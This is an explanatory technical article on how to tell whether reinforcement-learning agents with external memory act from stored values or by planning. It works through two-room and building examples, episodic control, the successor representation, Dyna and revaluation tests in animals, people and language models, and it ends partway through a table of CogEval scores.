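# How to tell whether an AI agent with external memory acts from stored values or by planning

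## Cached values, planning and external memory

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning where an agent, a program that acts in an environment, learns from rewards what to do. Some of these agents have an external memory, a store they write to and read from while acting, which is separate from their learned weights and current activations. The store may hold vectors, text, or marks the agent has left in its environment. Agents that run on large language models commonly have an external memory because the model retains nothing between calls on its own.

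An agent may look up which action worked well before and repeat it, or it may look up facts about its surroundings and work out where each action would now lead. Both methods can produce the same action, so observing the action alone doesn't show which one the agent used. The distinction predates these agents. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan started from evidence that the brain has more than one system for making choices, and identified a trade-off between computational simplicity and the flexible, statistically efficient use of experience. Using a stored answer takes little computation, while calculating a new one takes more but makes better use of what the agent knows.

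### States, actions and cached values

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. A state *s* describes the agent's situation, and an action *a* is something the agent can do there. After each action, the environment moves to a next state *s'* and returns a reward *r*, a single number. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A transition is one step of experience, consisting of the state, action, next state and reward. "Markov" means that what comes next depends only on the current state and action. Real agents often see only part of the state, which is one reason to give them a memory.

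Rewards can come late, so the agent needs a measure of how good an action is in the long run. The standard measure, Q(s,a), is the total reward the agent can expect after taking action *a* in state *s* and following its policy from then on. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. When γ is 1, all rewards count in full.

A cached value is a stored estimate of how much reward an action brings, which the agent uses without working out what the action leads to. The best-known method for learning such estimates is Q-learning. After each transition it makes one correction:

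Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s',a') − Q(s,a)]

The maximum is over the actions *a'* available in the next state, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose the stored value is 5, the reward is 2, the highest stored value in the next state is 10, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The new experience gives an estimate of 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11, which is 6 above the stored value, so the stored value becomes 5 + 0.1 × 6 = 5.6. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, the stored values converge to those of the best possible policy.

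The correction uses the next state once, to find its best stored value, and then discards it. The stored result is the number 5.6, with no record of where the action led. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, describe a cached value as the stored answer to one particular query about the future. A cached value therefore predicts an amount of reward but not the states along the way. To act, the agent compares the cached values of the actions available in the current state and takes the action with the largest. This is model-free control, in which an agent chooses by cached values, or by a learned response that links a state directly to an action, without consulting a model of the environment.

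### Planning

A model, in this sense, is anything from which the agent can predict the next state and the reward, given a state and an action. Model-based planning means choosing by predicting the outcomes of actions with such a model and comparing them. For a single action the calculation is

Q(s,a) = Σ T(s'|s,a)[R(s') + γV(s')]

where T(s'|s,a) is the model's probability that *s'* follows, R(s') is the reward it predicts there, and V(s') is the value of carrying on from *s'* in the best way. The sum runs over all possible next states. To get V(s') the agent repeats the calculation one step further on, until it reaches the end of the task or stops and puts in an estimate.

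Planning algorithms differ mainly in how much computation they do. Value iteration sweeps repeatedly over every state, and Carvalho and colleagues note that each sweep takes a number of steps proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. Tree search needs less computation because it simulates only from the agent's current state. Programs that use tree search often rely on learned values to decide which branches to simulate. An agent can therefore use both cached values and planning, so finding cached values in an agent does not rule out planning. Some stores fall between cached values and planning, such as the successor representation, a table of how often each state is expected to follow from another.

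### The parts of an external memory

*From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language-model agents, describes how an agent uses memory in terms that also fit simpler agents. At time *t* the agent receives an observation o_t. A retrieval step takes o_t and the whole memory repository M and returns a small part of M, m_t = Retrieve(M, o_t). The policy then draws an action based on a fixed instruction, o_t and m_t.

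Agents with external memory can differ in what they write, how they address the store, what they retrieve, and how the retrieved content enters the choice. An agent may write a raw log of observations and actions, a corrected version of that log, or a general rule extracted from many logs. It may address the store by order in time, by similarity or by the rows of a table. The retrieved content may enter the choice as extra text in the model's input or as numbers that a network combines with its other inputs. Because the choice depends on the retrieved content m_t and not on the whole store M, it will stay the same if a researcher edits an entry that retrieval never returns, however heavily the agent relies on its memory in general.

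In a key-value store, each key is a vector that represents a past situation, and its value is whatever the agent stored under that key, which need not be an estimate of reward. To read from the store, the agent turns its current observation into a vector and retrieves the entries with the nearest keys. Some of the systems in the survey by Luo and colleagues also weight entries by age and importance. If the stored items are the returns that followed earlier actions, the agent can use them directly to choose an action, which is called episodic control.

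A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, reads a sequence of tokens called its context. An agent of this type writes to memory automatically, as each new observation, action and reward is added to the end of the context. It reads by attention: the network computes a weight for each earlier position, which sets how much information it takes from that position. When the context is full, the oldest tokens are usually removed first. Only the context counts as external memory, not the activations the network computes from it. In-context learning is adapting to a new task from the experience in the context, without changing the network's trained weights.

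A text notebook holds sentences that a language model has written to use later. In the type that Luo and colleagues call reflection, the agent reviews a finished attempt, writes a criticism or correction, and stores it as a separate entry. A later search can return that entry without the log it came from. A note such as "take the left door" may therefore be a conclusion whose premises are no longer in the store.

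An agent can learn to write to its memory. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) traces this idea to 2001 work by Peshkin and colleagues, who gave a reinforcement-learning agent extra actions that wrote to a memory, then fed the memory's contents back to it along with the environment state. In such a design, reward shapes the notes as well as the agent's other actions, so the notes don't have to describe the environment accurately as long as they help the agent earn reward.

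### Two rooms

A small example shows the problem. An agent stands at a junction. Left leads to room X, where the reward is 10, and right leads to room Y, where the reward is 4. The episode ends when the agent enters either room, and there is no discounting.

One agent has a value memory containing "left 10, right 4". Another has a map memory containing "left leads to X, right leads to Y, X holds 10, Y holds 4". Suppose each uses its memory in the obvious way. The first agent compares 10 with 4 and goes left. The second has to join two entries for each action (left to X, X to 10; right to Y, Y to 4) before it can compare the values, and then it also goes left. It could instead work backward from 10 to X to left. Either way it is planning, because its choice depends on what the entries imply about where an action leads.

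Q-learning would easily produce the value memory. If the estimate for left starts at 0 and α is 0.5, successive visits to X raise it to 5, 7.5, 8.75 and so on towards 10. An agent can build the map memory by visiting each room once. This difference isn't visible at the junction, where both agents go left every time until something changes, such as the reward in one of the rooms.

The example has one decision and one step of prediction, which is about as simple as planning gets. It leaves out much of what makes planning hard in practice, such as long action sequences, uncertain outcomes and irreversible mistakes. It still shows the difference between storing a judgment about an action and storing the facts behind that judgment.

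### Three questions that are easy to run together

People who ask whether a memory agent "plans from its memory" are usually asking several things at once.

One question is whether the agent uses its memory at all. If an agent trained for thousands of episodes in which left was always better, its weights may now favour left at any junction. It may still write and retrieve accurate notes without its choices depending on them, so accurate notes are weak evidence that the agent uses its memory.

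Researchers can also check what the memory contains. If it is text, they can read it, but reading does not show where an entry came from. An entry such as "left 10" could be the product of many small corrections, a record of one lucky visit, or the result of a plan that the agent worked out yesterday and wrote down. In the last case, the agent planned before writing the note, and today's choice is a lookup. The contents can also be incomplete. If the notebook has only "X holds 10, Y holds 4" and the weights encode which way each room lies, the agent has a full model of the environment, but the notebook contains only half of it.

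Another question is how the agent computes a choice from the contents of its memory. People skip this question most often, I suspect because knowing the contents seems enough to answer it.

The third question is what computation turns the contents into a choice. The contents limit the possible computations but don't determine which one the agent uses. An agent with the map memory, for example, might go left only because its notes mention that direction first, without using the complete map to plan. Swapping the order of the notes would reveal this shortcut, but other shortcuts would need other tests.

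### Trained model-free, planning when it acts

The term "model-free" can describe either how an agent learned or how it decides. A model-free training method adjusts the agent from rewards and experience without giving it a model or requiring it to build one. Model-free control, as defined above, is a way of choosing actions. The two often go together, and Q-learning with a table is a simple example.

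Each can also occur without the other. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the term "planning" covers both algorithms that use a model during training and algorithms that use one when making a decision. An agent that uses its model only during training can practise on transitions the model simulates, store the resulting values, and then choose at the junction by looking them up.

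More surprisingly, an agent can behave as if it plans even when no planner has been built into it. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The network had no built-in model or search procedure, though it could repeat its internal computation several times before each move. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99 per cent of the test levels. I2A, an agent with a built-in component for simulating the future, solved 84 per cent when they re-ran it in their own setup. Their network also solved considerably more levels when it had extra time to compute before its first move.

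Guez and colleagues defined planning by its effects: generalising to new situations, learning from little data, and making good use of extra thinking time. They asked whether a network that imitated a planning procedure almost perfectly should fail to count as a planner because it lacks an explicit look-ahead. The challenge is fair, but a definition based on effects is of limited help in identifying the mechanism. A large ResNet, a standard image-recognition network, solved 96 per cent of the same levels, so a high score alone reveals little about how a network works inside. The two-room example is also designed so that the effects are identical.

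Bush and colleagues studied the internal workings of a network of the same design. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. It can predict those consequences by any method, including with a model that exists only implicitly in its weights. In the Sokoban agent, they found internal representations of where it would later push the boxes, observed it revising these plans before moving, and steered its behaviour by altering them. This is good evidence that model-free training can produce a planner, but it comes from one architecture and one puzzle, so it does not establish how common this is. The agent also had no external memory and held its plans in its activations.

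An agent that writes notes to itself before acting raises a slightly different issue, which Hanna and Corrado examine. The Sokoban network plans through computation inside the policy, whereas in their model thinking is an action that the policy selects. This action earns no reward and leaves the environment unchanged, but it changes the agent's "thought state", which affects what the agent does next. They prove that an optimal policy never takes such an action, since thinking only delays the reward, but training can still favour it for a while. Their example is a corridor of ten positions with a goal at one end. The agent begins with one thought state in which it always walks away from the goal and another in which it walks straight there. After one round of policy improvement, it has learned to switch thought states first and then walk to the goal. After ten rounds, it walks to the goal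 without switching.

Thinking in this abstract sense does not require predicting outcomes, so the corridor agent is not a planner as Bush and colleagues define the term. But the way the agent arrived at its moves changed between the first round and the tenth, even though the training method stayed the same.

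## Ways a memory can produce a choice

A building slightly larger than the two-room one can show most of the possible mechanisms. A hall now leads east to the junction and west to a closet, where the reward is 5. A back door also opens onto the junction. From the junction, left still leads to room X, where the reward is 10, and right to room Y, where it is 4. An episode ends at the first reward, and there is again no discounting.

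Suppose the agent has completed three episodes. In the first, it went east from the hall to the junction, turned right and earned 4. In the second, it went west from the hall and earned 5. In the third, it came in by the back door, reached the junction, turned left and earned 10. Now it is back in the hall. The best plan is to go east and then left, for 10, but the agent has never taken that whole route. Whether it finds the route depends on what it wrote down and how it uses those entries.

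### Looking up what paid off

The simplest use of a memory is to check what each action earned in the same situation before. Lengyel and Dayan's *Hippocampal Contributions to Control* proposed this as a third way for animals to choose, alongside planning and habit, and called it episodic control. In their model, whenever a reward is larger than expected, the animal stores the sequence of states and actions that led to it. When it later reaches a state in a stored sequence, it repeats the rest of the sequence. If several sequences contain the state, it follows the one that earned the most. In the hall, the agent would have one sequence that earned 4 and another that earned 5, so it would go west.

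Episodic control can be sensible even though it ignores so much of what the agent knows. Planning involves a long calculation, and an agent with limited working memory will make errors in it. When the agent has little experience, the actions all look about equally good, so a small error can change which one looks best. Lengyel and Dayan simulated this in small random decision trees. Early in learning, episodic control earned more reward than a planner whose calculations contained random error, but it improved very little with further experience. Its advantage lasted longer in trees with more branches. They set the amount of error by hand, so the simulations show that episodic control can have an early advantage but not how long that advantage would last in a real animal.

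Blundell, Uria and colleagues (2016), in *Model-Free Episodic Control*, turned the idea into an agent that plays video games. Its memory is a table that records, for each state and action, the highest return the agent has ever received after taking that action in that state. An entry can rise but never fall, so if an action yields 10 once and nothing the next nine times, its entry stays at 10, and the agent will prefer it to an action that reliably yields 4. Blundell and colleagues point out that this makes the rule unsuitable for environments with much randomness.

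When a state isn't in the table, the agent takes a plain average of the values stored for the most similar states. In five Atari games, between about 10 and 60 per cent of lookups found an exact match. In a three-dimensional maze environment, fewer than 0.1 per cent did, so nearly every choice there depended on values from similar states.

Pritzel, Uria and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Episodic Control*, weighted the neighbours by their distance. Their agent, NEC, has a separate memory for each action. A neural network turns the current screen into a key *h*, and each entry *i* in the memory pairs an older key h_i with a value v_i. The estimate for an action is

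Q(s,a) = Σ w_i v_i

w_i = k(h,h_i) / Σ k(h,h_j)

k(h,h_i) = 1 / (‖h − h_i‖² + δ)

Here ‖h − h_i‖² is the squared distance between the two keys, and δ is a small constant (0.001) that keeps the similarity finite when the keys match exactly. The sums run over the nearest entries, and the experiments used 50.

Suppose the three nearest entries for "left" lie at squared distances of 0.009, 0.019 and 0.099 and have the values 10, 4 and 8. Adding δ = 0.001 gives 0.01, 0.02 and 0.1, so the similarities are 100, 50 and 10. Dividing each by their total, 160, gives weights of 0.625, 0.3125 and 0.0625, and the estimate is 6.25 + 1.25 + 0.5 = 8. If the nearest entries for "right" all have the value 7.5, the agent goes left. With a plain average, the estimate for "left" would be 7.33, and the agent would go right. A change in either the stored values or the distances, which come from the network's trained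 weights, can therefore change the choice.

The values in NEC can include an estimate as well as observed rewards. The agent adds up the rewards of the next *N* steps, with *N* set to 100, and adds the discounted value that its memory gives for the state it has reached. If the key is already in the memory, the agent moves the old value towards the new estimate, as in Q-learning, so a value can fall as well as rise.

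NEC learned quickly. After a million frames, its median score across 57 Atari games was 16.7 per cent, on a scale where 100 per cent is human performance. DQN, an agent that stores its learned values in the weights of a network, scored −0.7 per cent. By 40 million frames, a version of DQN that replays its more informative experiences more often had overtaken NEC, with 89.0 per cent against 83.3. An agent that changes its behaviour after a single success may therefore only be looking up stored values, so fast learning is poor evidence of planning.

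An episodic controller's choices count as model-free control, since a stored return contains no record of where the action led. *Forgetting Enhances Episodic Control With Structured Memories* holds that the controller is not a standard model-free agent, because it uses single remembered returns where a standard agent would use a trained estimator of value. That is a difference in how the agent learns, and it does not change how its choices are classified.

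### Planning over remembered transitions

Suppose the agent had written down its transitions instead of its returns. After the three episodes its memory would contain five of them:

| From | Action | To | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | East | Junction | 0 |
| Junction | Right | Room Y | 4 |
| Hall | West | Closet | 5 |
| Back door | Enter | Junction | 0 |
| Junction | Left | Room X | 10 |

The agent can run value iteration over these entries. It gives every place a value of 0 to begin with, then sweeps through the places again and again. In each sweep it sets a place's value to that of the best action stored there, using the values from the previous sweep:

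V(s) ← max [r + V(s')]

| | Hall | Back door | Junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sweep 1 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Sweep 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Sweep 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

During sweep 1, the junction's value is still 0, so going east from the hall appears to be worth 0, while going west is worth 5. The sweep raises the junction's value to 10, the larger of 10 and 4. In sweep 2, going east is worth 0 + 10, so the hall's value rises to 10. Sweep 3 changes nothing, so the agent can stop sweeping. It goes east because it has combined a transition from the trip to room Y with one from the trip through the back door.

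If the agent had acted on the figures from sweep 1, it would have gone west, as episodic control does. A planner that runs out of time can therefore make the same choice as an agent that doesn't plan.

This method also needs a different kind of retrieval. A search for entries that resemble the hall would return the two transitions that start there, and neither includes the 10 in room X. The agent has to either read the whole memory or use the junction it has just retrieved as its next query. The Episodic Planning Networks in *Rapid Task-Solving in Novel Environments* (Ritter, Faulkner and colleagues, 2020) read the whole memory, comparing all the stored transitions with one another before each move.

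When outcomes are uncertain, the agent can estimate their probabilities by counting how often each has occurred. If going east had led to the junction twice and to the closet once, the agent would estimate the chances at two thirds and one third. With the junction worth 10 and the closet worth 5, it would estimate the value of going east at 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 5, or about 8.3.

A memory of transitions is a limited kind of model. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) explains that it can be indistinguishable from an accurate deterministic model for the states and actions the agent has already tried, but the agent can't query it about any others. The paper adds that in a rich environment the current state usually won't match any stored state exactly. A planner that uses such a memory must then rely on similarity between states, as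 NEC does, or on a trained network that predicts transitions the agent has never observed.

### The successor representation

An agent can also store where its actions tend to lead in the long run, without storing the individual steps. This is the successor representation, which Carvalho and colleagues trace to a 1993 paper by Dayan. For a state *s* and a possible later state *z*, the table contains

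M(s,z) = expected Σ γ^t [s_(t+1) = z]

The bracket counts 1 when the agent is in *z* at that step and 0 otherwise, so M(s,z) is the expected number of future visits to *z*, with later visits counting for less. The agent learns the reward R(z) of each state separately. The value of a state is then

V(s) = Σ M(s,z) R(z)

or V = MR in matrix form. To compare actions, the agent keeps a row for each action in each state.

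For the original two rooms, M is small enough to write out. The rewards are 0 at the junction, 10 in X and 4 in Y.

| Starting from the junction | Junction | Room X | Room Y | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent always goes left | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Agent goes left half the time | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7 |
| Row for the action "left" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Row for the action "right" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The rows for X and Y contain only zeros because the episode ends there. Some papers use a slightly different table. For example, *M* in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* also counts the present state, which would put a 1 in the junction column of every row above. The values at the junction would not change, since the junction has no reward, but the value of being in room X would be 10 instead of 0.

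With only two rooms, the rows for "left" and "right" are the same as a list of transitions, because nothing happens after the agent enters a room. In the larger building, they differ. Suppose the agent filled in its table while it was in the habit of turning right at the junction. Its row for going east from the hall has a 1 for the junction, a 1 for room Y and a 0 for room X, which gives a value of 4. Going west gives 5, so the agent goes west. If someone placed it at the junction, it would use the same table to choose left, for 10. But its row for going east from the hall is still based on turning right at the junction.

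Carvalho and colleagues list this dependence on the agent's policy as one of the method's limitations. The method's main advantage is that when rewards change, the agent can compute new values with a single multiplication, without simulating anything. Adapting to a changed route is harder, because the table has no entries for individual steps that the agent could correct.

The agent can learn the table with nearly the same rule as Q-learning. After each transition it corrects the whole row for the state it has just left:

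M(s,z) ← M(s,z) + α[1(s'=z) + γM(s',z) − M(s,z)]

where 1(s'=z) is 1 if the next state is *z* and 0 if not. Because the rule is so similar, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, proposed the successor representation as the foundation for behaviour in people and animals that looks model-based.

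Researchers differ on whether an agent that uses such a table is planning. *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* calls the table a world model that makes planning possible through cached predictions, whereas Carvalho and colleagues distinguish it from a model because it discards individual transitions. The agent predicts what its actions lead to by looking up a stored prediction rather than working one out when it chooses. Treating the successor representation as a separate mechanism is safer for diagnosis, because an agent that uses it can fail where a planner would succeed, as happens in the hall.

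### Stored working states and intermediate results

A recurrent network carries a vector of numbers from one step to the next, which serves as its working memory. At the end of a task, the agent can write this vector to an external memory, keyed by some feature of the situation. When a similar situation comes up, the agent retrieves the vector, adds it to the network's current state, and continues roughly from where it stopped. The episodic LSTM in *Been There, Done That* (Ritter, Wang and colleagues, 2018) works this way.

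The contents of such an entry depend only on what the network had in its working memory at the time. In the building example, the entry could hold a preference for going east, a set of values or a map of all the rooms. The agent can act directly on a preference, but it still has to plan if it retrieves a map. Retrieval looks the same in either case, so showing that the agent restores old states does not show how it chooses.

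An agent can also store a partial result of a plan. Suppose that after finding room X, the agent works backward and adds a mark, "on the way to X", to three of its stored transitions: junction to X, hall to junction, and back door to junction. The next time it is in the hall, it retrieves the two transitions that start there and takes the marked one, without comparing rewards or looking ahead. The mark is useful only while X is the goal.

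Other intermediate results leave the agent more to compute when it chooses. For example, it might write down how many steps each place is from X, which is two for the hall and one for the junction. To use these numbers, it still has to look one step ahead by finding which places it can reach from its current location and choosing the one with the smallest number.

Marks of this kind can also be outside the agent, such as a chalk arrow on the hall's east door. As with a written note, though, the agent might have drawn the arrow after a single lucky trip rather than as part of a plan. Transformers can cache similar partial results in their activations at earlier positions in the context, but those activations are not external memory.

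### When the planning happens

A stored value or mark can be the result of planning, so it matters when an agent plans as well as whether it does. Van Hasselt and colleagues define planning as any extra computation that improves an agent's predictions or behaviour without new data. By that definition, an agent can plan during training, when it writes or updates its memory, or when it makes the choice.

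An agent that runs value iteration in the hall, just before it moves, is planning at the moment of choice. Van Hasselt and colleagues gave an agent in a small grid of four rooms a learned table of transitions. The agent searched a fixed number of steps ahead from its current position and used a cached value from Q-learning at the end of each branch. With a search depth of zero, this was ordinary Q-learning. Deeper searches helped the agent finish episodes in fewer steps.

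An agent can instead plan when its memory is updated. When it first earns 10 by turning left at the junction, it can check which stored transitions lead there, find the ones from the hall and the back door, and raise the stored value of both to 10. If any transitions led into the hall, it would check those next. This is prioritized sweeping, an algorithm that works backward from an unexpected result and handles the largest changes first. The next time the agent is in the hall, it reads "east 10, west 5" and goes east, using no more computation than if it had learned those numbers by trial and error.

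Episodic control records returns and prioritized sweeping uses a model, but Brea (2017), in *Is prioritized sweeping the better episodic control?*, showed that they are equivalent in some environments. In a deterministic environment shaped like a tree, only one path leads to each state, so working backward from the end of an episode only retraces the path the agent just took. Prioritized sweeping then computes the same values that episodic control gets by keeping the highest return, so no test of the agent's choices could tell the two methods apart in that environment.

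Sweeping backward and episodic control are no longer equivalent where paths cross. The junction can be entered from the hall or the back door. Sweeping backward from room X reaches both, while episodic control credits only the back door. Brea compared the two methods in a maze with many such crossings. Episodic control did well at first but soon fell behind even a Q-learning agent with a strong tendency to explore.

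How long an agent keeps its memories can matter as much as how it uses them. Brea also tested a version of sweeping that erased its transitions after every episode, and it was still close to optimal in the maze. A long maze episode gives the agent many chances to cross its own path and find connections there. This version would fail in the building described above, because the two halves of the best route come from different episodes.

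Many agents do a little planning when they write to memory. When an episode lasts more than 100 steps, for example, NEC completes the new value with an older one from its memory. Other agents plan considerably more. *Agentic Episodic Control* (2025) describes ERLAM, a 2020 method that links related episodes into a graph and passes new values along the links. Such an agent's memory holds states with values attached, much as in ordinary episodic control, but some of the values belong to routes the agent has never taken.

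If an agent plans during training and stores the results in its network's weights, it would still go east from the hall with its memory switched off. If it stores the values in an external table instead, the same planning computation changes the memory but not the weights, so erasing the memory before the choice would remove the values the agent uses to choose.

### How replay turns a model into cached values

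The best-known design for planning ahead of time is Dyna, which Sutton describes as a single loop in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*. The agent takes an action in the world, adds the result to its model and corrects its values. It then picks a state, uses the model to predict what an action there would lead to, and applies the same correction to its values as if that had really happened. It repeats this imaginary step *k* times for every real one. In the version called Dyna-Q, the agent makes the correction with the Q-learning rule.

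Suppose the agent in the building uses a learning rate of 1, so that each correction replaces the old value, and all values start at 0. When the agent first went east from the hall, the junction's values were still 0, so it stored 0 for east. After the three episodes, its values are "east 0, west 5" for the hall and "left 10, right 4" for the junction. With no further computation, it would go west from the hall. If it first replays one stored transition, from the hall east to the junction, the correction is 0 + max(10, 4) = 10. The hall's values become "east 10, west 5", so the agent's next lookup will send it east, even though it hasn't moved during the replay.

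That lookup involves no planning, and *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* states explicitly that none occurs between perception and action. The 10 for going east is a cached value, but it came from a model's prediction of what lies beyond the junction.

Sutton tested an agent closely related to Dyna-Q, but with its policy and state values stored separately, in a maze of 6 by 9 squares with a reward only at the goal. With no imaginary steps, each trip taught the agent about one more step of the route, counting back from the goal. With 100 imaginary steps for each real one, it had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip. With or without imaginary steps, the agent chose each move by consulting what it had stored for the current square.

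The model in this loop can be a trained network or a store of past transitions. Van Hasselt and colleagues argue that these differ less than they seem to. If a model matched every transition seen so far, and the agent used it only from states it had visited, the updates would be indistinguishable from replaying the stored transitions. In a small grid world, an agent with replay and a Dyna-Q agent with a learned network improved by similar amounts as the number of updates per real step increased. By this reasoning, even DQN, which most researchers call model-free, does a form of planning when it trains on its stored experience.

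A trained network can also produce transitions that never happened. If it wrongly predicted a door from the closet to room X, practicing on that prediction would raise the value of going west, and the agent would go there for a reward that doesn't exist. Replaying real transitions can't cause this error, although old entries can go out of date. A cached value based on an impossible transition is therefore a useful clue that a model was involved at some point.

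Many agents store both transitions and values, and for them the timing of replay matters. Suppose a researcher edits the memory so that room X contains only 1. An agent that plans at the moment of choice will calculate that going east is worth 4, through room Y, and will go west for 5. A Dyna agent will still read its stored value of 10 for east and go east. It will switch to west only after it has replayed the edited transition and then the one from the hall to the junction. If it does this between moves, it will adapt in a test that allows a pause before the choice, but not in a test without one.

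## Changing rewards and routes after learning

Psychologists have the same difficulty with animals. A rat may press a lever because it expects food, or only because pressing produced food before. In the early 1980s Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson separated these possibilities by changing the food's value after the rats had learned to press, a procedure called outcome devaluation. *Navigation through the complex world* (Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues, 2023) describes the classic version, in which experimenters pair the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the animal ill. The rat then gets the lever back, but pressing it produces no food.

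The devaluation happens away from the lever, so the rat never experiences pressing followed by illness. Researchers also withhold the food during the test so that the rat can't learn there that pressing now leads to something unpleasant. A rat that presses less must therefore have combined two facts it learned separately, that the lever gives this food and that this food is now bad. According to Mugan and colleagues, animals with extensive training often keep pressing anyway, although they remain sensitive to devaluation if researchers disrupt a brain region called the dorsolateral striatum. The test result can therefore depend on how long the animal has trained.

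Persistent responding can also result from not knowing which response earns which outcome, because planning around a worthless outcome requires knowing what leads to it. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) discusses an experiment by Gillan's group in which patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder more often kept responding for outcomes they knew to be worthless. The patients also knew less about which response earned which outcome. An artificial agent with a faulty memory can lack the same knowledge.

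A revaluation test can be used on any agent. The agent first learns a task. A researcher then changes a reward or a transition, and the agent observes the change without repeating its original choice. The agent then chooses once, without feedback.

### Two changes at the junction

The two-room example needs a short, unrewarded corridor between each door and its room. A researcher can then put the agent in a corridor and let it walk into the room, so that it learns what is there without turning left or right at the junction. After training, left leads to room X and a reward of 10, and right leads to room Y and a reward of 4.

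In the first test, the researcher empties room X and starts the agent in each corridor a few times. In the second, X and Y keep their original rewards, but the left corridor now leads to Y and the right one to X. Leaving out the corridors, which add nothing to the sums, the values at the junction are:

| Change | Method | Left | Right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X falls to 0 | Cached values | 10 | 4 | Left |
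| X falls to 0 | Successor representation | 1 × 0 + 0 × 4 = 0 | 0 × 0 + 1 × 4 = 4 | Right |
| X falls to 0 | Planning | To X, 0 | To Y, 4 | Right |
| Routes swapped | Cached values | 10 | 4 | Left |
| Routes swapped | Successor representation | 1 × 10 + 0 × 4 = 10 | 0 × 10 + 1 × 4 = 4 | Left |
| Routes swapped | Planning, updated model | To Y, 4 | To X, 10 | Right |
| Routes swapped | Planning, old model | To X, 10 | To Y, 4 | Left |

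The cached values don't change in either test because Q-learning corrects only the action the agent has just taken, and the agent hasn't turned left or right since the change. The successor representation adjusts to the empty room because it stores rewards separately from its predictions. After the swap, the agent corrects its prediction for the left corridor, but its row for turning left at the junction still ends in room X.

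An agent that switches its choice after the reward change therefore can't be relying on unchanged cached values, but it isn't necessarily planning. Swapping the routes is a stricter test, as long as the agent has updated its model. Otherwise a planner makes the same choice as an agent that only looks up old values.

### The same comparison in people

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* notes that researchers traditionally took success after a change in either rewards or routes as evidence of model-based learning. A human experiment published in 2017 compared the two kinds of change. Fifty-eight people each played 20 short games in which they watched two sequences of three pictures, each sequence ending in a reward. They then saw only the last two pictures of each sequence. In some games the rewards had been swapped, in others each middle picture now led to the other sequence's ending,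 and in four control games nothing had changed. Participants then rated which of the two starting pictures they preferred.

An agent with cached values would ignore both changes, and a planner that had learned them would adapt equally well to both. The participants adapted to both changes, but their preferences shifted more after the reward change than after the route change (t(57) = 2.89, p < 0.01). The route change still had a much larger effect than no change (t(57) = 9.05, p < 0.001). Participants also took longer to answer after a route change. A mixture of planning and the successor representation fitted these results better than either alone. The researchers noted that replay between the phases could also have contributed.

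People might simply learn about routes more slowly than about rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates a planner of this kind, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. In the two-room example, one visit to the empty room would lower this planner's estimate for X from 10 to 1, and it would go right. After seeing each swapped route once, it would still give the old routes a probability of 0.7:

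Left: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2

Right: 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.8

After a single observation of each change, this planner would go left, as the successor representation does, so it would look as if it used one. After seeing each route a second time, its estimates would be 6.94 for left and 7.06 for right, and it would switch to going right.

A second human experiment addressed this with a third kind of change, called policy revaluation, in which changing only a reward changes the best route. In the building with the hall, suppose room X holds 3, room Y holds 4 and the closet holds 5, so the agent goes west from the hall and turns right whenever it starts at the junction. A researcher then raises X to 10, and the agent discovers this when it starts at the junction. A planner will now go east from the hall and turn left. An agent with a successor representation will still go west, because its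 row for going east from the hall ends in room Y, as in the earlier example. The planner that is slow to learn routes will also go east and turn left, since no route has changed.

This experiment recruited 115 people, and the researchers excluded 27 for failing to learn the original task. The other 88 moved through rooms in a castle and made a single choice after each kind of change. The odds of switching to the new best option were about 2.2 times as high after a reward change as after a route change, and about 1.9 times as high as after policy revaluation. The odds after a route change and after policy revaluation did not differ reliably (p = 0.58). This pattern would be expected if people rely partly on stored predictions of where they will end up, and slow learning about routes doesn't explain it.

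### Testing language models with changed rooms

Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) turned tests of this kind into text prompts in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*. In one prompt, the model reads about a lobby with doors to rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads through room 3 to a chest with 10 dollars in room 5, and room 2 leads through room 4 to a chest with 50 dollars in room 6. The model then reads either that the chest in room 5 now holds 100 dollars or that room 3 now leads to room 6 and room 4 to room 5, and has to say which room to choose from the lobby.

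Other prompts tested shortcuts and detours. In a shortcut prompt, a new door in the lobby opens onto room 7, which leads directly to the 50 dollars. In a detour prompt, the usual door to the richest room is blocked, and the model has to use a new route. The table gives mean scores for four of the models. A perfect score is 1. The shortcut and detour scores are for the versions without teleportation.

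| | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 1 | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal one step away | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Reward revaluation | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Transition revaluation | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
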